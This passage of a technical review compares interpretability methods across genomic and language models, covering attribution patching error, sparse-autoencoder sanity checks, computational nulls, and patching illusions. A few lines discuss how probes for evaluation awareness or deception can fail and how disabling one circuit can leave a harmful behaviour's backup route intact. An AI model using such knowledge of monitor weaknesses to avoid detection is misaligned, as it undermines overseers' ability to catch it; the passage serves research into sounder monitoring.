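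These low correlations make the methods seem to disagree more than they do, because most letters in a sequence hardly matter and how they are ranked is mostly noise. If two methods agreed perfectly on which 10 of 500 letters matter most but put the other 490 in random order, their rank correlation would be only about 0.06.

Zhou and colleagues also compared the 20 highest-scoring letters from each method, which is more informative. They used the Jaccard similarity, the number of letters on both lists divided by the number on at least one. DeepLIFT and integrated gradients had the highest average, 0.494. Two lists of 20 with that similarity share about 13 letters, so the best pair agreed on roughly two thirds of the most important positions. Zhou and colleagues interpret 0.494 as agreement on fewer than half.

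Zhou and colleagues ran two further tests to find out which methods describe the model best. The deletion test masks letters one at a time, starting with the highest-scoring, and records the model's predicted probability of binding. If the scores are faithful, the probability should fall quickly, leaving a small area under the curve. The insertion test starts from a fully masked sequence and restores letters in the same order, so a faithful method should give a large area.

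For the transcription factor CTCF and the model NTv3, in silico mutagenesis produced the steepest fall, followed by LIME and integrated gradients. DeepLIFT and the categorical Jacobian produced the slowest. The results diverged within the first 20 to 50 letters, about the length of a motif and its surroundings. Across the five factors, integrated gradients had the smallest deletion area in most cases, but its results varied widely between sequences. No method was best in every case.

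The deletion test favors in silico mutagenesis because both measure the effect of changing letters. Masking also creates inputs unlike the training data. A slow fall in the model's output does not always mean that the ranking is bad. If a model relies on the GC content of a whole sequence, as may have happened for SP1 and TBP, removing any 20 letters changes the output little. A useful ranking should at least make the output fall faster than removing letters in random order does.

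### When disagreement is an error

Attribution methods that measure different quantities need not agree. Nagai and colleagues point out that some methods measure how sensitive the prediction is to small changes, while others divide the prediction into contributions that add up to it. In the capped network of Shrikumar and colleagues, the gradient is right to score each input 0, because a small change to one input has no effect. DeepLIFT is also right to score each input 0.5, because the two inputs together account for an output of 1. The categorical Jacobian differs even more because it concerns the model's predictions at other positions, so its near-zero correlation with integrated gradients is not a contradiction.

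This defence covers only some of the disagreement in the audit. DeepLIFT and integrated gradients both divide up the difference between the model's predictions for the sequence and for a reference, yet their lists of top letters still differed by about a third. The defence also doesn't fit how biologists use attribution maps. They usually present the highlighted letters as the ones that matter for binding, without restricting the claim to small changes or to a particular reference. If another reasonable method would have highlighted different letters, they need to say why theirs suits the claim.

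Zhou and colleagues reply to a related defence, that integrated gradients and similar methods satisfy mathematical axioms, such as the requirement that the scores add up to the change in prediction. Several methods can satisfy these axioms and still produce very different maps.

Disagreement between two methods is clearly an error when one is supposed to estimate the result of the other. For example, researchers use attribution patching to approximate activation patching with less compute.

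### Attribution patching as a straight-line estimate

Let a be a component's activation in one run of a language model, a + δ its activation in another, and M the output score of interest, such as a logit difference. Activation patching measures the true effect of the swap, M(a + δ) − M(a). A Taylor expansion breaks this effect into parts:

M(a + δ) − M(a) = ∇M·δ + ½ δᵀHδ + higher-order terms.

Here ∇M is the gradient at a, and H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes. Attribution patching keeps only the ∇M·δ term, so it assumes the score changes linearly with δ.

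If the score is f(a) = a² and patching moves a from 0 to 1, the true change is 1. The gradient, 2a, is 0 at the starting point, so attribution patching gives 0 × 1 = 0 and the component appears to have no effect. When patching moves a from 1 to 0, the estimate is −2, but the true change is −1. Adding the second-order term makes both estimates exact, because the second derivative H is 2 and the term therefore adds 1 in each direction.

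Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, found that most of this error in real language models arises after the patched component, as the change passes through the remaining layers. Earlier fixes had focused mainly on the curvature of the component itself. If the component in the example just output a and a later layer squared it, the component's own curvature would be zero, and a local fix would leave the estimate at 0. Across three model families, the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times the local curvature and almost uncorrelated with it (r = 0.04). A correction based on local curvature produced errors above 750%, worse than no correction.

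They instead add the term ½ δᵀHδ for the network as a whole. The full Hessian H would be far too large to compute, but the formula only needs the product Hδ, which comes from differentiating ∇M·δ. This takes one extra backward pass for each component.

The second-order estimate can overshoot when δ is large. For example, if a score levels off as M(a) = 1 − e^(−a), moving a from 0 to 3 changes it by 0.95. The straight-line estimate is 3, and the second-order estimate is 3 − 4.5 = −1.5, which has the wrong sign. Zhang and Wang address this by splitting the move into several smaller steps and recalculating the gradient and curvature at each one. With five steps, the estimate in this example is 0.88.

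They tested the corrections on 14 combinations of model and task. For each, they measured the average error on the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. The table gives five of the results. The name task is the one about John and Mary.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
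| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual recall | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B, factual recall | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% |

The correction works very well for names in most models, although a single step overshot badly in one, Pythia-410M. For factual recall, the five-step correction still left errors of 32% to 64% across the five models tested, so researchers should check the most important components for this task by activation patching.

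An error of this size can lead researchers to leave a component out of a circuit. One attention head in GPT-2 that detects repeated names ranks 7th by activation patching but 27th by attribution patching, which underestimates its effect by a factor of 4.4. A researcher who kept the top 20 heads would have left it out. With the one-step correction, it ranks 12th.

Zhang and Wang also propose a way to find doubtful estimates without running activation patching. Their reliability score divides the size of the second-order term by the size of the straight-line estimate:

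R = |δᵀHδ| / (2|∇M·δ|).

A value near 1 means the omitted term is about as large as the estimate. The misranked head had a score of 1.32. In Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 89% of the components with errors above 50%, but it also flagged many others. It flagged 40% of all components, and only 36% of those had errors that large. On the name task in GPT-2, correcting only the flagged components gave 97% of the benefit of correcting all of them, with 28% of the computation.

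### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

Researchers can check attribution patching against activation patching, the method it approximates. They have no such reference for sparse autoencoders, because nobody knows which features a language model uses. They can instead fit an autoencoder to an untrained network and see whether the results look worse than those from the trained model.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, did this with the Pythia family of language models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In one version, they replaced all the weights with random numbers that had the same mean and variance as the originals. In another, they kept the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each input token, and randomised everything else. They also used the models as they were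 before training. As a control, they gave the trained model a new random embedding each time a token appeared, even if the same token had appeared before.

They then automatically scored 100 features from each autoencoder. A language model wrote a description of each feature, then used it to judge whether marked tokens in other texts activated that feature. For Pythia-6.9B, the AUROCs for trained and random networks overlapped, while the control was close to chance. In the smallest models, random networks scored noticeably lower than trained ones, but the gap narrowed as model size increased.

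Features from the random networks mostly responded to one token or a few, while features in later layers of the trained networks responded to a wider range of tokens, as features for abstract concepts would. This helps to explain why the scores overlap. A description such as "activates on the word *river*" is easy to write and check, and it can be true of a random network because random layers still turn the same word into similar activations. In that case it accurately describes a pattern in the text, and a high score is no evidence that the network learned anything. Heap and colleagues cite an earlier study of chess games in which features from trained networks were considerably better than those from random ones, so the overlap may depend on how much of the meaning is already visible in single tokens.

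Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model intact and restricted the autoencoder instead. An autoencoder has an encoder, which decides when each feature is active, and a decoder, which holds the direction that each feature adds to the activations. They froze one or the other at random values, or let the decoder directions move only slightly from their random starting points. The restricted autoencoders came close to fully trained ones on four standard measures:

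| Measure | Restricted | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Automatic interpretability score | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Probing with a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing the model's knowledge | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The restricted versions were not completely random, though. With a frozen decoder, the encoder still learns when to use each direction. Directions that could move had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting points, which allows an angle of up to 37 degrees. That is considerable freedom when an autoencoder has more than 70,000 features to adjust. The comparison shows that full training barely improves scores on these measures, but it doesn't show that the trained features are meaningless. Korznikov and colleagues found more direct evidence of a problem on artificial data with known features, where three of four autoencoder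 designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the features while explaining 71% of the variance.

### Testing against computational nulls

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns the comparison with random networks into a statistical test. The researcher first chooses a measure T of how good an explanation is, such as a probe's accuracy, and calculates it for the trained network. The same analysis then goes through B computational nulls, for example B copies of the network with new random weights. The p-value is

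p = (1 + number of nulls with T at least as high) / (B + 1).

If 3 of 100 random networks do as well as the trained one, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. Twenty random networks are enough to reach significance at the usual 5% level, since the smallest possible p is then 1/21, or about 0.048.

The paper applies the test to three kinds of linear probe, with 100 random networks for each. Probes on every layer of BERT, a 2018 language model, predicted the sentiment of film reviews much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on copies of BERT with random weights. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers beat those on the random copies, and by much less than they beat a baseline that always chose the most common label.

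BERT may still have learned something about sentiment despite the sentiment result. The words of a review reveal a good deal about its sentiment, and random layers preserve much of the information about which words it contains, so the null was hard to beat. BERT's advantage over the null also grew in later layers, and it might have been significant in a test on more than the 1,000 sentences used here.

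The third probe predicts the latitude and longitude of places from a small Pythia model. Its nulls kept the trained embeddings and randomised only the later layers. The embeddings alone explained 45% of the variance, roughly 100 standard deviations above guessing. Passing them through random layers reduced this to 38%. The trained network's final layers were about 25 standard deviations above the random ones, so the trained layers did add something. But the 25 standard deviations depend on how little the random networks vary among themselves, and the gain in variance explained was small.

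The right null depends on the claim being tested. Besides random weights, *Dead Salmons* lists shuffled labels, partly trained networks, networks with one randomised block, and random rotations of the activations. A rotation would be a good test of a claim about individual neurons, because it replaces each neuron with a mixture of many, but it would be useless for testing an ordinary linear probe, which can fit rotated activations just as well.

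Training the same probes on a network with random weights might have exposed that probes for evaluation awareness were relying on prompt format. In the dataset that Noël examined, word counts alone separated test prompts from ordinary requests almost perfectly. A random network probably preserves enough information about the words for a probe to do nearly as well, which would have shown researchers that a high AUROC was not evidence of awareness. But a probe that does better on a trained network than on a random one could still have learned the wrong concept, such as layout, which a trained network also represents better.

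Simple methods that need no theory of features are another useful comparison. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained probes on sparse-autoencoder features and on ordinary activations for 113 classification tasks. They simulated a practitioner who uses validation data to pick the best method for each task, with and without autoencoder probes as an option. With plenty of balanced training data, the practitioner chose an autoencoder probe for 14 tasks, and having the option slightly lowered average performance. Autoencoder probes also gave no overall advantage when data was scarce, classes were unbalanced or labels were wrong, and they often did worse than logistic regression when the test prompts differed from the training prompts.

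### Evidence from selected examples

Nulls and baselines help only if researchers report them, and genomics researchers often report very little. Zhou and colleagues surveyed 3,575 papers from 2010 to 2025 that applied interpretability methods in genomics. They had a language model extract details from each paper and checked 100 papers by hand, with 98% agreement. In 86% of the papers, researchers used a single interpretability method. Nearly half relied on visual inspection to validate the results, and only 2.81%, about 100 papers, included laboratory experiments. Most showed one to three successful examples and mentioned no failures.

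The search terms also covered protein research and general measures of feature importance, so these figures don't describe sequence-to-function models specifically. Using one method can also be reasonable if it suits the claim. The lack of reported failures is harder to defend, because a few good examples are easy to find. If a method locates the true binding site in only 5% of sequences, a researcher who checks 100 sequences has an 88% chance of finding at least three successes. Zhou and colleagues illustrate this with two maps from their own audit, one with its peak exactly on the known site and another with its peaks entirely outside it. For most of the factors, failures were far more common.

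Examples can mislead even when nobody picks them by hand. A common way to interpret a neuron in a language model is to list the sentences that activate it most. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) describes neuron 221, whose top sentences in one dataset strongly suggested song titles. Its top sentences in a second dataset, which contained 58,645 sentences from Wikipedia, had nothing to do with song titles. According to a later survey, *Interpretability in Activation Space Analysis of Transformers* (2023), the neurons in the study showed an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across four datasets.

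A neuron may seem to represent different concepts in different datasets because sentences from the same dataset tend to cluster together in activation space. The top sentences for a neuron are the ones that lie furthest out in its direction. Within one dataset, these are often close neighbours, so they resemble each other and suggest a clear concept, but in another dataset, different sentences lie furthest out. Listing more top sentences from the same dataset wouldn't reveal the problem, so *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* recommends testing on several datasets. The survey also reports that some directions in BERT kept a consistent meaning across datasets, so the results don't rule out general concepts.

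### A tiered standard for reporting

Zhou and colleagues propose seven guidelines, which they group by effort. They regard the low-effort ones as mandatory.

| Effort | Guideline |
|---|---|
| Low | Apply at least three methods of different kinds and report how far they agree |
| Low | Compare the scores with random scores and with results on shuffled sequences |
| Low | Choose numerical criteria before looking at the explanations |
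| Low | Report results for all test sequences, and explain how representative any examples are |
| Moderate | Test faithfulness by masking letters, and compare with random masking |
| Moderate | Repeat the tests under different conditions, such as GC-rich and AT-rich DNA |
| High | Run laboratory experiments with controls, register the targets in advance and report every result |

They recommend working upwards through the tiers, and stopping if the methods strongly disagree or do no better than random scores. Always stopping at strong disagreement is too strict, because methods that measure different quantities can disagree without error. Agreement can also mislead, since several gradient methods may share a meaningless component. It would be better to compare methods that estimate the same quantity, and to settle disagreements with a direct measurement where feasible. The listed controls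 randomise only the scores or the DNA, so adding a network with random weights would show whether the explanation depends on anything the model learned.

Zhou and colleagues recommend choosing targets for laboratory experiments at random from the whole range of scores, including known regulatory elements that the method scored low. If a biologist mutates only 20 high-scoring sites and 18 of them turn out to matter, the method has few false alarms, but the biologist still doesn't know how many important sites it missed. The same advice applies to any check that takes too much work to run on every case. A safety researcher who reads only the transcripts that a deception probe flags could estimate how many cases the probe missed by also reading a random sample of the rest.

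## Interventions and the ways they mislead

When attribution methods disagree, researchers can often settle the question by changing something and recording what happens to the output. Biologists can make the change in a living cell or only in the input of a genomic model, while AI researchers make it inside the language model. Where the change is made affects what the result means, and even a careful intervention can suggest the wrong mechanism.

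### Removing, inserting and moving a motif

Nagai and colleagues describe three tests that biologists run on genomic models. Biologists remove a motif from a sequence to test whether it is necessary for the prediction. They insert the motif into random sequences to test whether it is sufficient to raise the prediction without its usual surroundings. They move it to test whether its position, or its distance from other motifs, matters.

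An insertion test needs many random sequences, because any one of them may contain another motif by chance. Koo, Majdandzic and colleagues (2021), in *Global importance analysis*, express the test as a formula. If f is the model's prediction and x₁ to x_N are the background sequences, the global importance of a pattern at position i is

importance = (1/N) × Σₙ [f(xₙ with the pattern at position i) − f(xₙ)].

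Anything a background contributes by itself cancels in the subtraction, and chance interactions with the pattern tend to average out.

Koo and colleagues applied this to ResidualBind, a network that predicts how strongly a protein binds short pieces of RNA. The protein RBFOX1 prefers the motif UGCAUG (RNA has the letter U where DNA has T). The researchers inserted this motif into 1,000 synthetic sequences of 41 letters. Each additional copy, up to three, raised the prediction by about the same amount, but the effect was smaller when two copies were very close together, as expected if two proteins obstructed each other. The results held for seven kinds of background, including shuffled sequences and real ones with weak or strong binding. Other researchers use only real sequences as backgrounds. *TSPTFBS 2.0*, for example, describes inserting plant motifs at five positions in 1,000 sequences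 from the unbound set.

Koo and colleagues compare their method to a randomised trial, but it tests the model rather than the proteins. For nearly all the proteins, adding G and C letters near one end of the RNA raised the predicted binding. Koo and colleagues don't know why, but suggest that several steps of the laboratory protocol could have caused it. The insertion test correctly identified something the model relies on, but finding out whether the proteins rely on it too would require measurements on real RNA.

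### What laboratory interventions measure

The laboratory counterpart of the insertion test is the massively parallel reporter assay, or MPRA. The experimenter synthesises thousands of DNA sequences and places each one next to a weak promoter and a reporter gene with a barcode, a short tag that identifies the sequence. After the cells take up this DNA, the experimenter counts each barcode in the cells' RNA and DNA. *Single-nucleus epigenomic dysregulation unmasks genetic risk-associated neurodegenerative glia states* defines activity as

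activity = RNA count / DNA count,

averaged over a sequence's barcodes, of which there were about 100. Dividing by the DNA count corrects for sequences that entered more cells than others.

An MPRA measures what a sequence can do outside its normal place in the genome, and the result depends partly on where the experimenter puts it. Bose, Tovar and colleagues (2025), in *Massively parallel reporter assay reveals promoter-, position-, and strand-specific effects*, note that most of these experiments use a single promoter, layout and orientation. *Retinoblastoma protein activity revealed by CRISPRi study* compared reporter genes in cultured cells with the same regulatory regions in the developing fly wing. Two related proteins had very different effects in the wing but almost identical effects on the reporters.

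CRISPR interference instead tests whether a regulatory element is necessary. It uses Cas9, an enzyme that a short guide RNA directs to a chosen stretch of DNA. Biologists disable the enzyme's ability to cut, then attach a protein to it that silences the surrounding DNA. They then measure whether a gene becomes less active or the cells grow differently. The regulatory element stays in its normal place in the genome.

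Massively parallel reporter assays (MPRAs) and CRISPR screens give very different impressions of how much DNA is functional. *Massively parallel characterization of transcriptional regulatory elements* reports that 41.7% of more than 680,000 candidate sequences were active in an MPRA. *Multicenter integrated analysis of noncoding CRISPRi screens* (Yao, Tycko and colleagues, 2024) combined 108 screens that used CRISPR interference and related methods. Only 4.79% of the 53,197 candidate elements perturbed in these screens overlapped a region with a detectable effect.

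These percentages are compatible. A sequence may activate a reporter gene even though no gene near its normal location depends on it. The CRISPR screens also measured only 56 genes and some growth-related traits, so they would miss an element that regulates a different gene. Many real effects are small, and another enhancer may compensate when one is silenced.

Two ways of disrupting the same DNA can give different results. Around the gene GATA1, the results of separate CRISPR interference experiments had an average correlation of 0.56 with one another, but only 0.21 with the results of experiments that cut the DNA. A cut typically changes a few letters, while interference silences a wider region. An experiment can therefore show that a stretch of DNA is necessary only under the kind of disruption it used.

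### Experiments on the model itself

Language-model researchers can ask the same two questions about a component such as an attention head.

| Question | In a genomic model | In a cell | In a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the output need it? | Scramble the motif | Silence the element by CRISPR interference | Ablate the component, or replace its activation with one from a corrupted run |
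| Is it enough to restore or raise the output? | Insert the motif into random sequences | Test the sequence in an MPRA | Restore the component's clean activation in a corrupted run |

Ablating part of a language model is a real experiment because it changes the system the researcher wants to understand. For example, they may find that the model stops answering "Mary" when they ablate an attention head. They can also repeat the experiment exactly, with and without the change, for every head in the network, which no biologist can do with a cell. Mutating DNA inside a genomic model usually gives the biologist only a prediction about the cell, as when scrambling TGACTCA lowers the model's output.

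A biologist who only wants to audit a genomic model is in the same position as the language-model researcher. An ablation gives direct evidence only about how the model behaves on the prompts tested.

An intervention shows what the altered model does, but the researcher wants to know how the unaltered model works. Changing letters in a genomic model's input still produces a DNA sequence, though perhaps an unusual one, whereas changing activations inside a network can produce a state that no input would cause.

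### Activations the model never produces

Suppose a component's natural activations are pairs of numbers that fill a disc of radius r around zero. Patching the first number from (r, 0) into (0, r) gives (r, r), which lies outside the disc, 1.41r from the centre. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove that patching single coordinates will eventually produce a point outside the natural region unless that region is a box aligned with the axes. They also found that three common methods moved language models' activations away from their natural distribution: adding an average difference, replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and patching a learned subspace.

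This is sometimes harmless, such as when later layers ignore the unnatural part. Grant and colleagues give a small example where it isn't. A network has three hidden units and classifies an input as A if their sum is above zero. Inputs of class A and class B each come in two kinds. As in steering, the researcher adds the average difference between the two classes to a B activation to turn B into A.

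| Activation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first kind | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A, second kind | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B, either kind | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, first kind, plus average difference | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, second kind, plus average difference | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The intervention succeeds for both kinds of B, but for the first kind it works through unit 3, which no natural input activates. A researcher who looked only at the output would wrongly conclude that they had reproduced how the network recognises A. Averages can also mislead in this network, since the midpoint between the two natural A activations has a sum of 0 and wouldn't be classified as A.

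An unnatural activation can also have an effect that appears only in some contexts. Grant and colleagues added a third class, C, and a number representing context to the example. The network classified the altered activation as A when this number was below 0.75 and as C when it was above. With natural activations, the network would answer C only if the number exceeded 1.25. Testing only contexts with low numbers would not have revealed the problem.

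How researchers corrupt a prompt matters for the same reason. Zhang and Nanda compared adding random noise to a key word with swapping in a similar one, such as "Colosseum" for "Eiffel Tower". In a test of factual recall, noise made the most important group of layers look two to five times as important as replacement did. Under noise, one early attention head that normally helps in the task about John and Mary appeared to hurt performance, and its usual attention pattern largely disappeared. Zhang and Nanda consider their evidence that noise breaks the model's normal mechanisms tentative, but they recommend replacement because it leaves an ordinary prompt.

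Some software now checks for unnatural activations automatically. *reward-lens* (2026), a library for studying reward models, records a component's normal activations and computes their mean μ and covariance Σ. It then measures how far a patched activation a lies from them:

D = √((a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ)).

It flags activations with D above 2, and treats them as harmful if the patch's effect is at least 10% of the original difference between the runs. An ordinary activation in d dimensions typically has a D of about √d, or 28 for a component with 768 dimensions, so a cutoff of 2 would flag almost everything unless the distance is rescaled. The 10% threshold can also mislead, because a small effect on the tested prompts doesn't rule out a larger one in another context.

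It helps to borrow a habit from genomics and average an intervention's effect over many backgrounds, which for a language model means many prompts and wordings. Noël did this for an evaluation-awareness probe with 36 pairs of wordings, and Grant and colleagues recommend testing interventions in varied contexts. Reports should give the spread along with the average, because opposite effects can cancel. For example, ResidualBind predicts that the protein VTS1 binds more strongly when its motif lies in the loop of a folded RNA than when it lies in the stem. An average over random sequences would hide this difference.

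The other habit is to measure a dose-response curve, as Koo and colleagues did by inserting one, two and then three copies of a motif. Grant and colleagues mention language-model experiments that multiplied features by up to 15. An effect that appears only at such strengths is weak evidence about the feature's normal role, so researchers should also try strengths that occur naturally. But the shape of the curve isn't conclusive. In the three-unit example, adding the average difference to the first kind of B has no effect until two thirds of it has been added. Moving in a straight line from that B activation to the first kind of A has the same threshold, although it works through unit 1.

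Researchers can also penalise unnatural activations while searching for a direction to patch. Grant and colleagues found that this made patched activations in a language model diverge less from natural ones without reducing the patch's accuracy. In artificial tasks, directions trained with such a penalty also worked better on new classes. Grant and colleagues caution that smaller divergence makes hidden pathways less likely but doesn't rule them out.

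### Backup components

Ablation can also miss components that have backups. If either of two attention heads is enough to produce the right answer, removing one has no effect, but removing both makes the model get the answer wrong. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites research in which redundant pathways compensated for an ablation.

Shapley values average each head's effect over both orders of restoring the heads, so each head gets 0.5. This is fairer than giving both zero, but it doesn't show how the heads work together, because other arrangements can produce the same scores.

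| How two heads combine | Effect of removing one | Effect of removing both | Effect of restoring one alone | Shapley value of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Both are needed | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Their effects add | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The Shapley values are the same in all three rows, but the results of removing one head and of restoring one head, taken together, distinguish them. Genomics researchers do the equivalent when they test whether a motif is necessary and whether it is sufficient.

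*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) applies this reasoning to circuit discovery, calling the three arrangements OR, AND and ADDER. It proves that corrupting components in a clean run can't recover all parts of an OR gate, and that restoring components in a corrupted run can't recover all parts of an AND gate, so a researcher needs both interventions. It also shows that the smallest circuit that reproduces a behaviour needs only one branch of each OR gate. A developer who disabled such a circuit to prevent a harmful behaviour could therefore leave another route to that behaviour intact.

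Running both tests still won't find every backup, because some components are inactive until another one fails. They contribute nothing in a clean run, so neither ablating them nor restoring their clean activations has any effect. To find them, a researcher has to ablate the main component and then test the others again. Testing every pair takes many runs, since GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads and therefore 10,296 pairs, and larger groups may matter too. Researchers have also measured such non-additive effects in models of single cells.

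### A direction that works for the wrong reason

Interventions on whole components are often too coarse, because one component can carry several kinds of information. Researchers therefore also patch single directions in activation space. If v is a direction of length 1, patching along it changes the target activation to

a_new = a_target + (v·a_source − v·a_target) v,

and leaves everything perpendicular to v unchanged. If the output then changes as expected, it is tempting to conclude that v carries the information.

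*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows that this conclusion can be wrong. A direction can combine two parts, neither of which carries the information to the output. One part is causally disconnected, meaning it differs between the two inputs but no later layer uses it. The other is dormant, meaning it could change the output but normally has the same value for both inputs. Patching along the combined direction uses the difference in the disconnected part to activate the dormant part.

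Their smallest example is a network that simply returns its input x. Its three hidden values are (x, 0, x), and its output is

y = 2h₂ + h₃.

The first hidden value, h₁, has no effect on the output. The second, h₂, can affect the output but stays at 0, and the third, h₃, carries the input to the output. Suppose the target input is 1 and the source input is 5, so the hidden values are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Patching along the combined direction v = (1, 1, 0)/√2 adds (2, 2, 0) to the target's hidden values. They become (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The source input would have produced the same output, although the patch left h₃ unchanged. Patching h₁ or h₂ alone would not have changed the output.

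Makelov and colleagues then looked for this effect in GPT-2 small, using the task about John and Mary, in which the model needs to know which name came first. They used distributed alignment search, a method that adjusts a direction by gradient descent until patching it changes the answer as intended. They searched an MLP layer that earlier research had found to contribute little to the task, and the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output.

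The MLP layer has 3,072 hidden values but only 768 outputs, so at least three quarters of its hidden dimensions are disconnected from the output. To test a direction, they removed its disconnected part and patched along what remained. In the residual stream, they treated the part of a direction that the name-copying heads can read as connected. The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the correct name. A reduction of 100% eliminates the preference, and a larger one reverses it.

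| What they patched | MLP layer | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction found by the search | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Only its connected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

In the residual stream, all three patches had similar effects, as expected if the direction carries the order of the names. In the MLP layer, most of the effect depended on the disconnected part. Patching the entire layer made the model slightly more confident in the correct name. If the layer normally supplied the order of the names, patching the entire layer should have worked at least as well as patching one direction.

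Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern for facts, for instance when they made a larger GPT-2 model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". They also proved a close link between patching a direction and a popular way of editing facts in a model's weights. This would explain an earlier finding that such edits succeed even in layers that don't seem to store the fact. Changing a behaviour by editing one layer doesn't show that the behaviour originates there.

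### The dispute over the word "illusion"

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who developed distributed alignment search, accept that such directions are common but regard this as a fact about how networks represent information. They argue that natural activations vary in many directions and that a useful direction need not avoid the disconnected ones.

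Wu and colleagues support this with the three-value network. Makelov and colleagues consider the direction h₃ faithful, but it also has a disconnected part, because raising h₃ by 2 and lowering h₂ by 1 leaves the output unchanged. Wu and colleagues calculate that without this part, patching from 5 into 1 gives an output of only 1.8, so the test would reject the good direction.

This calculation uses the remaining part at its reduced length. Makelov and colleagues instead describe patching along the subspace that the remaining part spans, which means scaling it back to length 1, and the output is then 5. But the combined direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 also gives 5 under this version of the test, because the network has a single output and every direction therefore has the same connected part once that part is rescaled. The small network shows that the illusion is possible, but the test can't separate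 good directions from bad ones in a network with only one output.

Wu and colleagues also question the evidence from GPT-2. The patch in the MLP layer made the model choose the other name in only 4.2% of cases, compared with about 85% in their own work on another task, and they interpret the low rate as a failure to find anything. They add that a reduced preference can be meaningless, since a model whose confidence falls from 50.5% to 50.25% has lost half its preference. That concern doesn't apply here, because GPT-2 initially favoured the correct name by about 33 to 1, and a reduction of 46.7% brings this to roughly 6 to 1. The patch had a substantial effect, though it was rarely large enough to change the answer.

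Their criticism of the experiment on facts is stronger. Makelov and colleagues fitted a separate direction to each pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. A direction fitted this way can produce the desired answer without capturing anything general about how the model stores facts. The experiment on names doesn't have this problem, because its test sentences used different names, objects and templates from those used for fitting.

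The two groups disagree less about GPT-2 than about the meaning of "illusion". In their own experiments, Wu and colleagues found that the residual stream carries the order of the names and that the MLP layer carries hardly any of it. Whether the MLP direction is an illusion depends on the claim being made about it. Patching it does give a researcher some control over the output, but the claim that the layer normally uses this direction to represent the order of the names is not supported. A safety researcher would need that second claim to predict the model's behaviour without the patch.

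### Negative controls for a search

Biologists routinely include sequences that shouldn't work. *Simultaneous epigenomic profiling and regulatory activity measurement using e2MPRA* describes a pilot library of 400 sequences that included 50 random stretches of the genome and 100 scrambled sequences as negative controls. The filler between motifs can also skew the results. *Lentiviral single-cell MPRA of synthetic enhancers reveals motif affinity-based encoding* describes using random DNA as filler, filtered to remove known motifs, because a hidden motif in one fixed background could have biased every measurement.

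The obvious equivalent for a language model is to patch along a random direction of the same length. This is a fair control for a direction chosen in advance, but it is too weak for one optimised by an algorithm. Most random directions have very little effect, so the optimised direction will look important by comparison, whether or not the model uses it.

A better control repeats the whole search on a network that can't contain the mechanism. Makelov and colleagues did this by replacing the MLP layer's weights with random numbers. The search still found a direction, and patching it had a stronger effect than patching the direction found in the trained layer. So the original 46.7% was not evidence that the layer had learned to represent the order of the names. This control applies the logic of the computational nulls in *Dead Salmons* to an intervention instead of a probe.

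## Accurate predictions without the mechanism, and the test of unseen changes

When biologists delete a motif from a genomic model's input, the result is useful only if the model makes accurate predictions for altered DNA. Differences between people provide a natural test, because everyone carries a slightly different version of the DNA around each gene. Two groups ran this test in 2023 and found that models that scored well on unseen stretches of the genome could barely predict how a gene's activity differs between people.

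### Comparing genes and comparing people

*Personal transcriptome variation is poorly explained by current genomic deep learning models* (Huang, Shuai and colleagues, 2023) tested four models against the genomes and RNA measurements of 421 people. The best known of the four, Enformer, reads about 197,000 DNA letters at a time. The models had learned from the reference genome, a single standard human sequence. The test covered 3,259 genes whose activity earlier research had linked to at least one nearby variant, a place where the DNA differs between people. For each person and gene, Huang and colleagues wrote the person's single-letter variants into the reference sequence and ran the models on the result.

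Enformer's predictions from the reference genome had a correlation of 0.57 with the typical activity of the 3,259 genes. With personal genomes, the correlation across genes within one person averaged 0.55. But when Huang and colleagues compared people one gene at a time, the correlations centred close to zero for all four models.

Sasse, Ng and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking of deep neural networks for predicting personal gene expression from DNA*, found the same in brain tissue from 839 people. The correlation across people between Enformer's predictions and measured activity averaged 0.01 across 6,825 genes and ranged from −0.76 to 0.84. It was significant for 598 genes but negative for 195 of these, meaning that people with higher predicted activity tended to have lower measured activity.

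No model that sees only DNA could reach a correlation of 1 here, since gene activity also depends on age, health and laboratory noise. To find out how much is achievable, both groups used a simple linear method called PrediXcan. As Dubey and Shen (2026), in *Personalized gene expression prediction in the era of deep learning*, explain, it fits a separate equation for each gene,

predicted activity = β₁g₁ + β₂g₂ + … + βₘgₘ,

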